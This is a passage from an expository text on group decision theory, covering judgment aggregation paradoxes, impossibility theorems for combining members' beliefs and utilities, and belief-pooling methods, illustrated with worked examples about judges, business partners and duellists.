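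They don't have to agree on an exact weight. If Ana proposes 0.55 and Ben proposes 0.45, the third project wins either way. But if Ana insists on 0.7, they have no best choice until they agree on how much each of them counts, and their preferences among the projects don't determine that. Voting on w once they know the projects wouldn't help either, because Ana would want it above 0.6 and Ben would want it below 0.4. They are more likely to agree if they fix the weights before they know which projects will come up.

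The other condition is that the members have the same beliefs. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) calls this rather restrictive, because much disagreement is about facts. Nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity, but they disagree widely about how to achieve them. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover groups whose members have different beliefs, so Keeney's proposal to add up members' expected utilities, each based on that member's own probabilities, needs a separate defence.

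## Majority votes on connected questions of fact

Ana and Ben could add up their utilities because they agreed on the probabilities. A group whose members disagree about the facts has to settle what it believes before anyone can work out its best choice. That step can go wrong even if the members care only about the truth and only have to answer yes or no.

### Three judges and a contract

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct was of a kind that would breach it. They answer as follows:

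| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly, but the majority's three answers violate it because different majorities support the two premises, and only the first judge belongs to both. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this "doctrinal paradox" in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson had noticed a similar problem in 1837.

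The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons about connected questions. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) gives the example of a three-member committee on climate change. One member thinks that emissions are above a threshold, that emissions above it would cause warming, and therefore that there will be warming. Another accepts only the claim that emissions are above the threshold, and the last accepts only the claim that such emissions would cause warming. Each premise then has majority support, but a majority rejects the conclusion.

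The questions may come up at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, the majority's answer may be inconsistent with the first two.

Majority voting can't produce a contradiction between just two claims, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who would have to accept both claims. With three claims, there may be no one who belongs to all three majorities. Majority voting can therefore produce a contradiction exactly when the questions include three or more claims that can't all be true together but could be if we dropped any one of them.

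### List and Pettit's theorem

The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. A set of judgments is complete if it accepts every claim or its negation, consistent if it never accepts both, and deductively closed if it includes every claim under consideration that follows from those it accepts. Even if every member's judgments have these three properties, no procedure can guarantee that the group's do too while meeting three conditions:

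1. Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of such judgments.
2. Anonymity: it doesn't matter which member holds which judgments.
3. Systematicity: the group's answer on each claim depends only on the members' answers on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The example of the three judges proves this for a group of three. Two of them accept that the contract was valid, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that these are not both true. By anonymity and systematicity, the court must treat the three claims alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a valid contract and a breach. But then it must accept that the contract was valid, which it has rejected.

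For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge says yes to both premises and the other says no to both. With an even number, we can have half the judges accept the claim that both premises are true and half reject it. The court then has to accept both this claim and its negation, or neither.

Systematicity is the most demanding condition. Under it, the court cannot treat premises differently from conclusions, or require more support for a finding against the defendant than for one in his favour. Relaxing anonymity helps much less, because Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later proved that the impossibility remains even if the procedure may give members unequal influence, as long as no one is a dictator.

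### Arrow's theorem as a special case

We can describe the partners' rankings of the three office buildings as yes-or-no judgments too:

| | A better than B? | B better than C? | A better than C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The answers are the same as the judges'. Transitivity connects these questions, just as the law connected the questions in the contract case, and the majority's inconsistent answers form Condorcet's cycle.

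Dietrich and List use this translation to derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties from a more general theorem about judgments. The general theorem replaces systematicity with two weaker conditions. The group's answer on each claim must depend only on the members' answers on that claim, in a way that may differ between claims, and the group must accept any claim that all its members accept. When the claims are connected closely enough, only a dictatorship meets both conditions for every profile. For rankings, these are Arrow's independence and Pareto conditions, and the claims are connected closely enough when there are three or more options.

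The connections matter because they carry one member's power from claim to claim, as transitivity did in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

The contract case lacks some of these connections, so the court can meet the weaker conditions without a dictator. It could accept each claim only if all three judges do, and otherwise accept its negation. All three judges find the defendant liable exactly when they all accept both premises, so the court's answers are always consistent. Under this rule, however, a single judge can block a finding of liability.

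A similar default fails for rankings. Suppose Ana and Ben, as a group, accept each of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C" only if both of them agree with it, and otherwise accept the reverse. If Ana ranks the buildings B, A, C and Ben ranks them A, C, B, the group puts B above A, A above C and C above B, which is a cycle.

An impossibility result also holds when a group judges only what must be true, rather than what is true. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, study claims that something holds in every situation within reach, where the situations form a ring. With the four seasons as the ring, for example, a panel might judge whether a reservoir is sure to stay full throughout spring and summer, throughout summer and autumn, throughout autumn and winter, and throughout winter and spring. If the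 first and third claims are true, the second must be as well. Nagai and Ono prove that when claims are linked in this way, any procedure that handles every profile, respects unanimity and treats accepting a claim the same way as denying it must be a dictatorship.

### What the court can do

The court could vote only on the premises and derive the verdict from them. This premise-based procedure finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. It can also go against the person making a claim. In an example from Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), an appellant deserves a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if a confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. A majority rejects each ground, so a court voting on premises refuses the retrial that two of its three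 judges support.

Premise-based voting also rewards dishonesty. In the contract case, the second judge thinks the contract was valid but the defendant didn't breach it. If she votes, against her own belief, that the contract was invalid, she gets the verdict she believes is right. And a group may not agree on which claims are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person may reason from several claims to a conclusion, while another is surer that the conclusion is false and therefore rejects one of the claims.

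Alternatively, the judges could vote only on liability. This conclusion-based procedure clears the defendant and gives the second judge no reason to lie, but the court has no view on why he isn't liable. It can't tell the parties whether their contract was valid, which they may need to know if they are still doing business under it. A committee that must justify its decisions would have the same problem.

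The court could also take the questions in a fixed order, following the majority unless earlier answers already settle the matter. The result then depends on the order:

| Order of questions | Decided by majority | Follows from those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Validity, breach, liability | Valid contract, breach | Liable |
| Validity, liability, breach | Valid contract, not liable | No breach |
| Breach, liability, validity | Breach, not liable | No valid contract |

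The last question always gets the answer that most judges reject, so whoever sets the order has the same kind of power as someone who controls the agenda in a vote on buildings. With many questions, it can also be hard to check whether each new answer is consistent with the earlier ones. Nagai and Ono give an efficient way to check this for the claims they study.

Deferring to one judge always produces consistent answers, but it makes the other two redundant and loses whatever they know. List and Pettit suggest giving one member this authority only when the majority's answers conflict, and allowing the others to appeal. They think company directors have a similar role. In the contract case, the first judge would find the defendant liable and either of the others would clear him, so the court would still need a reason to defer to one judge rather than another.

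Other repairs give no answer here. The judges could require a majority of more than two thirds on each of the three questions, which guarantees consistency. With three judges that means unanimity, and they aren't unanimous on any of the questions. They could instead choose the consistent set of answers that differs least from their own, counting one point for each answer that each judge would have to change. Each judge's own set scores 4 and the only other consistent set, three noes, scores 5, so the judges' three sets tie.

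Discussion might help, as it might with majority cycles. Majority voting gives consistent answers if we can line up an odd number of members so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose own answers are consistent. The three judges can't be lined up this way, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

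### Overruling a unanimous verdict

Premise-based voting can produce a verdict that every judge rejects, not just a majority, as the economist Nehring (2005) shows in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*. In his example, a defendant owes damages if he had a duty to take care, he was negligent, and his negligence caused the harm. Each of three judges rejects a different one of these premises, so all three think he owes nothing. But two judges accept each premise, so a court that uses premise-based voting awards damages.

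A simple remedy in this case is to require more than two thirds of the votes for each premise. If all three premises pass, fewer than a third of the judges reject each one, so at least one judge must accept all three and support the award.

The remedy doesn't work for some other decisions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe will hire a supplier if it meets at least two of four requirements. All three think it meets the first, and each thinks it also meets a different one of the other three. They all want to hire the supplier, but only the first requirement gets a majority, so the group rejects it. Requiring unanimity on each requirement would give the same result. If one vote were enough to count a requirement as met, the group could hire a supplier that nobody wants. This would happen if each partner thought the supplier met only one requirement, and a different one in each case, because the group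 would then find that it met three.

A group can use a procedure that decides each criterion separately, follows the members when they all agree on a criterion, and never lets extra support for a criterion count against it. Nehring proves that when a decision requires meeting more than one but not all of four or more criteria, every such procedure except dictatorship can overrule a unanimous verdict on the decision itself.

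Nehring thinks this is a serious fault in some groups but not in others. If three partners are investing their own money and all expect a loss, it would be strange for them to invest just because a majority accepts each premise of an argument for investing. If they are trustees investing for a child, however, only their judgments matter, not their preferences. When the evidence for each premise is separate, their verdicts on whether to invest add nothing to their judgments of the premises. Nehring concludes that the trustees may rightly overrule their own unanimous verdict. He finds this somewhat paradoxical, because any one of them, acting as sole trustee, would rightly refuse to invest.

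This argument removes one objection to the award of damages, but it doesn't show that the award is correct. Suppose that each judge is right about any premise 70% of the time, that all their errors are independent, and that each premise had a 50% chance of being true before the vote, regardless of whether the others were true. A premise accepted by a 2–1 vote then has a 70% chance of being true, because two opposing votes cancel out. The chance that all three premises are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the defendant probably owes nothing. If the judges are right 90% of the time, the chance is about 73%. The court needs to consider its doubt about each premise when it judges the conclusion, but it discards that doubt by recording each premise only as accepted.

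### Groups as agents

List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience*, argue that a group can be rational only if its judgment on a claim is not, in general, a function of its members' judgments on that claim. They believe that a group with a suitable procedure can be an agent in its own right, although its judgments still depend on what its members contribute. In the award of damages, for example, the court reaches a verdict that none of its judges accepts. As Moen describes the argument, we can't attribute such a judgment to the members, so we have to attribute it to the group. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe Pettit as wanting to personify political communities, so that the group as a whole has to answer for its reasons.

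Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects the conclusion that group agency is irreducible to individual agency, arguing that this conclusion depends on an unstated premise about how a group's intentions relate to its members' attitudes. We can explain the court's verdict without mentioning a group mind, because anyone who knows how the judges voted on each premise, and that the law determines the rest, can work it out. A defender of group agency could reply that we still call a person an agent even if we can explain her decisions by what happens in her brain.

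However, unlike the parts of a brain, judges can foresee the verdict and vote to change it. All three judges in the damages case think the defendant owes nothing, and any one of them can bring about that verdict by falsely rejecting one more premise. The court then reaches the verdict its members wanted, so a group's judgments are less independent of its members' aims when the members vote strategically.

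Even if the court is an agent with consistent beliefs, it has only answered yes or no, and finding a best choice requires probabilities.

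## Groups that disagree on both facts and values

When a group's members disagree about both probabilities and utilities, the simplest approach is to average each of them. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, adapts an example of Raiffa's in which this fails. Alice and Bob must choose between options x and y, whose results depend on whether the world is in state s₁ or s₂:

| | Alice | Bob | Average |
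|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of s₁ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Utility of x in s₁ | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Utility of x in s₂ | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Utility of y in s₁ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Utility of y in s₂ | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected utility of x | 4.4 | 4.1 | 6 |
| Expected utility of y | 5.0 | 6.9 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but x ranks higher on the averages, which violates the Pareto condition. Alice prefers y because she expects s₂, where y is better for her, and Bob prefers y because he expects s₁, where y is better for him. Either would switch to x if they adopted the average probability of 0.45.

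Different weights can fix this example. If Bob counted nine times as much as Alice in both averages, the group would choose y. But the same weights would fail in some other choice.

### Setting beliefs and values separately

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved that no formula of this kind works in general. They assumed that a group maximises expected utility and that its procedure meets four conditions:

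1. The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
2. The group's values depend only on the members' values.
3. If all the members have the same beliefs, the group adopts them.
4. The group's choice is always Pareto optimal, judged by each member's own beliefs and values.

The only procedures left are those in which one particular member's beliefs always become the group's.

The first two conditions stop a group from judging an event more likely because its members hope for it. For example, the partners' estimate of demand shouldn't rise just because Ana has become more eager to launch. Still, a critic might suspect that these conditions cause the problem, since a procedure that used beliefs and values together would have more information.

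### Dick and Jane

In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed that dropping those two conditions does not help a pair of people find a compromise. In their example, Dick and Jane agree on which of three prizes is best and which is worst, and the third prize, r, comes in between. They disagree about how good r is and about the probability of an event E:

| | Dick | Jane |
|---|---|---|
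| Probability of E | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Utility of r (worst prize 0, best prize 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose Dick and Jane want a joint probability P for E and a joint utility U for r that respect every preference they share. Consider a bet that pays the best prize if E happens and the worst prize otherwise. Both prefer this bet to any chance of the best prize below 10%, so P must be at least 0.1. Both prefer any chance above 30% to the bet, so P can be at most 0.3. Comparing r with chances of the best prize in the same way shows that U must be between 0.1 and 0.4. On a graph of P against U, the possible compromises fill a box with Dick at the bottom left corner and Jane at the top right.

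The average of their positions, P = 0.2 and U = 0.25, is in the middle of the box. To see whether it is acceptable, we can offer them these two gambles, which pay the worst prize whenever they don't pay anything better:

| | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 80% chance of r | 4% chance of the best prize |
| Second gamble | 21% chance of the best prize | 20% chance of r |

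Dick values the first gamble at 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.044 and the second at 0.039. Jane values them at 0.124 and 0.119. Both prefer the first gamble, but someone with the average position would prefer the second, valuing it at 0.082 and the first at 0.072.

With a little algebra, we find that the first gamble is better exactly when

(P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) > 0.01

Dick's position gives (−0.1) × (−0.15) = 0.015, and Jane's gives 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. The average position gives zero.

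Some other points in the box still pass this test, but we can make it stricter. Write ε for a small positive number, change the 4% chance to 3.5% plus ε, and change the 21% chance to 21.5% minus ε. The first gamble is then better exactly when

(P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) > 0.015 − ε

Dick and Jane both prefer the first gamble however small ε is. Inside the box, P is never more than 0.1 away from 0.2, and U is never more than 0.15 away from 0.25, so the product on the left can't exceed 0.015. It reaches that value only at Dick's and Jane's corners. Every other point fails once ε is small enough. For example, a group that started at Dick's position and raised P to 0.11 would have a product of 0.0135, and would fail when ε is 0.001.

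So the pair can adopt only Dick's whole position or Jane's whole position. It can't combine Dick's probability with Jane's utility, because that corner of the box scores −0.015.

The same argument works for any two people who assign different probabilities to some event E, agree which of two prizes is better, and disagree about the utility of a third prize r measured against those two. If the person who thinks E more likely gives r the lower utility, we swap the two gambles.

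### Why the weights don't work

Harsanyi's theorem leads to the same result more quickly. It makes the pair's value for any gamble a weighted sum of Dick's and Jane's expected utilities. Let w be Dick's weight and 1 − w be Jane's, and apply the sum to three gambles:

- The best prize if E happens: P = 0.1w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 − 0.2w
- The prize r for certain: U = 0.1w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 − 0.3w
- The prize r if E happens: P × U = 0.01w + 0.12(1 − w) = 0.12 − 0.11w

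Multiplying the first two lines gives P × U = 0.12 − 0.17w + 0.06w². This agrees with the third line only if w² = w, so w must be 0 or 1. Either Dick or Jane must therefore get all the weight, whereas Ana and Ben could choose any weights because they agreed on the probabilities.

A stronger Pareto condition requires the group to prefer an option if at least one member does and nobody prefers the alternative. Both weights must then be positive, and the calculation shows that no solution remains. Even Dick's own position fails, because he is indifferent between the bet on E and a 10% chance of the best prize, while Jane prefers the bet, so the condition requires the pair to prefer it.

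They could try letting Jane decide whenever Dick is indifferent. The pair would then prefer the bet to a 10% chance of the best prize, but would prefer any chance above 10% to the bet. No chance would be exactly as good as the bet, so the pair would break Howard's Equivalence rule.

### Larger groups

Dick and Jane's gambles used lotteries with known odds. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved similar results in Savage's framework, which doesn't assume such lotteries, and for groups of any size. In place of lotteries he relied on Savage's assumption that events can be divided as finely as we like. The result depends on which Pareto condition the group has to meet, as Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, sets out for a related framework:

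- If the group only has to be indifferent when all its members are, it must adopt one member's beliefs, together with either that member's utilities or their exact reverse. The reverse is possible for the same reason that Harsanyi's original theorem allowed negative weights.
- If the group has to prefer an option whenever every member does, it must adopt one member's beliefs and utilities.
- If it has to meet the stronger condition that ruled out Dick's position, there is no solution.

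In a group of two, one member must supply both the group's probabilities and its utilities if the members' beliefs differ and their utilities are neither equivalent nor exactly opposed. With three or more members, the conditions are more demanding. If no member's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', the group must adopt one member's utilities. If no member's utilities are a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant, the group must adopt one member's probabilities. If both conditions hold, the same member supplies both.

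Without these restrictions, a larger group can sometimes find a real compromise. Suppose that Sam joins Dick and Jane. He gives E a probability of 0.05 and r a utility of 0.55:

| | Probability of E | Utility of r | Value of r if E happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Sam | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.0275 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.0525 |

Since 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.0525, the three averages are consistent. The group can use P = 0.15 and U = 0.35, and its value for any gamble on E with these prizes will be the average of the members' values. It therefore respects every preference they all share, even under the stronger condition, although no member shares its position. Sam prefers the second of the two earlier gambles, so the group no longer has to follow Dick and Jane's shared preference.

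This works because the three members' probabilities and utilities have no overall tendency to rise or fall together. With two people who differ on both, there is always such a tendency. A larger group can avoid it, but not always. Each further event or prize adds another equation that the weights must satisfy, and three people have only two weights to adjust, since the third follows from the other two.

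### How this differs from Arrow's theorem

| | Arrow's theorem | Two people who differ in both respects |
|---|---|---|
| What the members supply | Rankings | Probabilities and utilities |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Required | Not required |
| Effect of comparing members' utilities | Can remove the impossibility | Does not remove it |
| Where the conflict arises | In at least one profile | In every profile of this kind |
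| What the group must have | A complete, transitive ranking | Preferences that fit expected utility |
| What remains possible | One member prevails in every profile | The group adopts one member's position in each profile |

Independence relates a group's rankings in different profiles, but Dick and Jane's problem arises within a single profile. Rejecting Independence therefore doesn't help them, and neither does Little's objection about groups with only one decision to make.

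Comparing utilities doesn't help because it could only set the weights. If everyone agreed that a gain of 1 on Jane's scale mattered twice as much as a gain of 1 on Dick's, w would be one third, and the calculation has already ruled out that value.

Under Arrow's theorem, the partners could also hope that the troublesome profiles would never come up. Dick and Jane can't, because their disagreement is itself the troublesome profile, and it is common for two people to disagree a little about both the odds and the stakes. Even if Jane's numbers were 0.101 and 0.101, which would make the box tiny, only its two corners would survive. In practice, Dick and Jane would then lose very little by choosing either corner, but the theorem doesn't measure that loss.

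The result, however, requires much more of the group than Arrow's theorem does. If Dick and Jane add up their expected utilities, each using his or her own probabilities, they get a complete and transitive ranking that respects every shared preference. That is enough if the only goal is to avoid cycles. But the ranking doesn't come from one set of beliefs and one set of preferences, so it doesn't provide a best choice in the sense of decision analysis.

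Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish call the two surviving positions autocratic. Such an autocrat has less power than a dictator in Arrow's sense, whose strict preferences prevail in every profile. Dick and Jane could adopt Dick's position on a medical question and Jane's on a financial one, or toss a coin each time, so neither would have lasting power over the other.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's first two conditions take away this freedom. They require the pair's values to depend only on the members' values, and its beliefs only on the members' beliefs. Suppose the pair adopts Dick's utilities in some profile. It must then adopt them whatever he and Jane believe, as long as their utilities stay the same. Whenever their beliefs differ, it must also use Dick's probabilities, because it can't combine his utilities with Jane's probabilities. Since the pair's beliefs can't depend on what the members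 want, it must still use Dick's probabilities when their utilities change. Adopting his utilities in one profile therefore makes him a dictator over beliefs in every profile.

For two people, such a procedure also has a drawback when they agree on the facts. They might then want to add up their utilities, as Ana and Ben did. But under the procedure, the group's values can't depend on whether its members' beliefs differ, so the group must still use Dick's utilities.

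This result supports step 3 of the argument against group decisions better than Arrow's theorem does, because it concerns beliefs and preferences together and covers ordinary disagreements. It also gives supporters of one-person rule a new argument, since Dick and Jane can be coherent and respect what they both want only by adopting one member's position. But Dick's position and Jane's meet these requirements equally well. Metschl points out that a decision maker who consults a panel and adopts one expert's position is choosing arbitrarily unless there are independent reasons to ignore the others. Under the stronger Pareto condition, no option works, including one-person rule.

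### Assumptions a critic could reject

Some people doubt that rational disagreement about facts would last. Harsanyi held that people with the same information should have the same beliefs. The economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, their current probabilities must be equal if both people know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. Metschl replies that a group often has to decide before it can remove its disagreements, and that the information that would settle them may not exist.

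The theorems assume that a prize's utility doesn't depend on which event occurs. If Dick and Jane add up their expected utilities with equal weights, they break this assumption. On a scale where the best prize is worth 1, r is worth 0.325 to the pair when E happens and about 0.23 when it doesn't. The pair would therefore give up r for a 28% chance of the best prize if E didn't happen, but not if it did. The value of r changes because Jane gave E three times the probability that Dick did, so her utility for r gets three quarters of the weight when E happens.

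One person's utilities can often reasonably depend on events. The standard example is whether the person lives or dies, since money is worth different amounts in the two cases. But the pair's utility for r depends on whether E happened, even though neither Dick's nor Jane's does, and it is hard to find anything about the prize that justifies this.

Dropping the assumption also means that the pair's choices no longer determine what it believes. Suppose a bet that pays the best prize if E happens is worth 0.2 to the pair. E might have a probability of 0.2 and the prize a value of 1 if E happens, or E might have a probability of 0.5 and the prize a value of 0.4. The pair would make the same choices in both cases. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, found that dropping the assumption permits a continuous range of compromises, but only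 by leaving probabilities and utilities badly underdetermined.

One way to determine them is to ask people what they would choose if the probability of E were some stated number. When Schervish and colleagues added this kind of information, the general impossibility returned for two people. Mongin doubts that everyone could make sense of such a question, because it asks them to state preferences based on beliefs they don't hold. He also shows that, under this approach, three people can still find compromises if their utilities are related in the right way.

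Dick and Jane could give up a complete group ranking and rank one gamble above another only when they both prefer it. As a group, they would then prefer the first of the two gambles in the example, but would not rank a bet on E against a 20% chance of the best prize. This respects everything they agree on, but it leaves many decisions without a best choice.

Jeffrey allowed a person's preferences to have gaps, as long as she could fill them coherently. Dick and Jane can coherently fill the gaps in their shared ranking only by agreeing with Dick about everything or with Jane about everything. Their ranking is therefore less like one person's incomplete preferences than it first appears.

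Buchanan would deny that a group has to choose as a rational person does, and so that it has to maximize expected utility. His objection is more convincing for a legislature than for Mongin's case of an insurer who consults a panel of experts before deciding which policy to sell. The insurer is a person, and it seems natural to hold him to the same axioms as the experts. Replacing expected utility with a more permissive theory of choice is not enough to avoid impossibility either, since Gilboa and colleagues note that researchers have found similar results for wider classes of preferences.

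**The Pareto condition for uncertain options.** In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) describes the theorem as a clash between two kinds of consistency. The group has to satisfy the same axioms as its members, and it has to respect their shared preferences. He reports that most writers on the subject would give up the second, usually because they see the first as a requirement of rationality. Mongin thinks that claim needs its own defence when applied to a group. He prefers to argue against the Pareto condition directly, partly because people can agree on an option for opposite reasons, as Alice and Bob did.

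Applying the Pareto condition to uncertain options forces a group to accept some factual judgments just because its members share them. If everyone prefers $100 to nothing and would rather win the $100 if one event happens than if another does, the group must think the first event more likely. The condition may seem obviously right because people have authority over what they want, but they have no such authority over facts, which we can check against logic and evidence.

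Mongin uses an urn of 90 black balls and 10 white ones to show how this can go wrong. Two people each draw a ball without showing it to anyone, and put it back. They then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks there is a 90% chance that the other ball was black, so they answer "odd". Someone who drew a black ball answers "even".

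If both answer "odd", an observer who knows how the game works can infer that both drew white balls. The observer should then be certain that the total is two, which is even, although both people think it is probably odd. Both would rather bet on an odd total, and a group that followed this preference would lose the bet. Once they heard each other's answers, they would work this out too and change their minds. The example therefore shows that unanimous preferences can be a poor guide while the members' evidence is still private, but not that a group should overrule its members after they have shared what they know.

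A weaker condition might avoid the conflict. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds that a group can maximise expected utility and update its beliefs rationally if it only has to be "minimally Paretian". Mongin leans towards applying the Pareto condition to outcomes alone, with separate procedures for merging probabilities and utilities. But these procedures require knowing each expert's probabilities and utilities. If the insurer knows only which policies the experts prefer, he can't tell whether they agree about the risks or only about the ranking.

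## Decision rules for groups that disagree on the facts

Two men have agreed to fight a duel, but either can still back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing and being killed. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning, so his expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, and both men prefer it to no duel. Gilboa and colleagues use this example against the Pareto condition, which would require the group to prefer the duel too. The men want opposite outcomes, and they agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity, because it rests on differences in beliefs and in values that cancel out.

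If a group is allowed to ignore spurious unanimity, the impossibility theorems for people who disagree on both facts and values no longer apply. The group still needs a way to use its members' conflicting beliefs.

### Averaging probabilities and utilities

Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto condition only for options whose results depend on events that all members consider equally likely. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group that maximises expected utility meets this restricted condition exactly when its utilities and its probabilities are both weighted sums of its members':

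U = a₁·u₁ + a₂·u₂ + … + aₙ·uₙ

P = b₁·P₁ + b₂·P₂ + … + bₙ·Pₙ

The belief weights b add up to 1 and can differ from the utility weights a. With equal utility weights, the group's utility is (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whichever man wins, so it prefers no duel whatever the probabilities.

The first step of the proof shows how a condition about agreed probabilities determines what the group should believe when its members disagree. Suppose every member gives an event E a probability of one half, but the group thinks E is more likely than that. Take two outcomes x and y, of which the group prefers x. Every member is indifferent between "x if E happens, otherwise y" and "y if E happens, otherwise x", but the group prefers the first. This violates the condition, so the group must also give E a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues then assume that we can divide events as finely as we like, and derive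 the weighted sum for every other event.

The drawback is that the group sometimes overrules its members. In Raiffa's example, Alice and Bob both preferred y, but x ranked higher on their averages. Raiffa thought the averages were right, and the restricted condition lets the group choose x because Alice and Bob disagree about the probability of s₁. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the shared preference in such cases gives society no reason to approve. They don't argue that the duel, for example, should not take place.

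Dietrich objects that the restricted condition still allows some spurious agreement. Suppose everyone in Britain believes that leaving the European Union would harm the economy. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers said so and were right, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. They agree on the probability that matters, but for opposite reasons. Dietrich therefore requires the group to follow a shared preference only when its members agree on all the probabilities.

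### Pooling beliefs so that evidence has the same effect

Averaging probabilities also causes trouble when the group learns something. Suppose Ana gives strong demand a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.2. A survey then produces a result that is three times as likely if demand is strong as if it is weak. By Bayes' rule, each partner multiplies the odds of strong demand by 3. Ana's odds go from 4 to 1 up to 12 to 1, and Ben's go from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4:

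| | Before the survey | After the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.68 |

But the survey would move one person who started at 0.5 from even odds to odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The group therefore reaches 0.75 if it averages first and then updates, and 0.68 if its members update first. If both partners value waiting at 0.7, they should launch at 0.75 and wait at 0.68, so whoever chooses when the group hears about the survey can determine whether it launches.

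Geometric pooling removes this problem. Instead of adding the members' probabilities for each possible state of the world, the group multiplies them, using the weights as powers:

P(s) is proportional to P₁(s)^b₁ × P₂(s)^b₂ × … × Pₙ(s)^bₙ

The group then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two states and two equally weighted members, the group's odds are the square root of the product of the members' odds. Ana and Ben's combined odds start at √(4 × 1/4) = 1, and the survey raises them to 3. If they each update on the survey before combining their odds, they get √(12 × 3/4) = 3. The probability is 0.75 either way, because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

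Dietrich proves that, when there are at least three states, a group must average its members' utilities and pool their probabilities geometrically if it wants to be rational over time as well as at one moment. He requires the group to maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule, respond smoothly to changes in its members' preferences, and meet his weak Pareto condition. His theorem concerns evidence that rules out some of the states. Ana and Ben have only two states, so ruling one out would settle their question. Their survey therefore illustrates a related condition from statistics rather than the theorem itself.

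A revised version of the duel has three possible states: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon and would win with it. The second man is also more reckless than before and gives his own death a utility of 0. Both men still want to fight, but averaging their beliefs and utilities gives the duel a value of −0.75. They then learn that the second man has no better weapon. If the group updates its averaged beliefs, the value rises to 0.08, so the group should approve the duel. If the men update first and the group then averages their new beliefs, the value is −0.19. With geometric pooling, the value rises from −0.74 to 0.01 whether the updating comes before or after the pooling.

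Geometric pooling has costs of its own. If one member with any weight gives a state a probability of zero, the group must do so too, however likely the others think it is. The result also depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Ana's 0.8 and Ben's 0.2 for strong demand pool to 0.5. Now suppose they split weak demand into "modest" and "none":

| | Strong | Modest | None |
|---|---|---|---|
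| Ana | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Product's square root | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Pooled | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

The pooled probability of strong demand rises to 0.625, although neither partner has changed their own estimate. A simple average would have stayed at 0.5. Dietrich replies that averaging has less of an advantage in practice than it seems to, because people tend to revise their probabilities when someone describes the possibilities in more detail. That is a fair point, but Ana and Ben still need a way to choose which list of states to use.

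### Telling bets from shared risks

The restricted Pareto condition excludes many agreements that seem sound. Suppose a computer scientist has an idea for a company that would earn $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She gives success a probability of 0.9 but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor gives it only 0.3, but he puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The restricted condition doesn't apply to their deal because they disagree about the odds. Yet the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, since the investor would like it even better if he shared her optimism.

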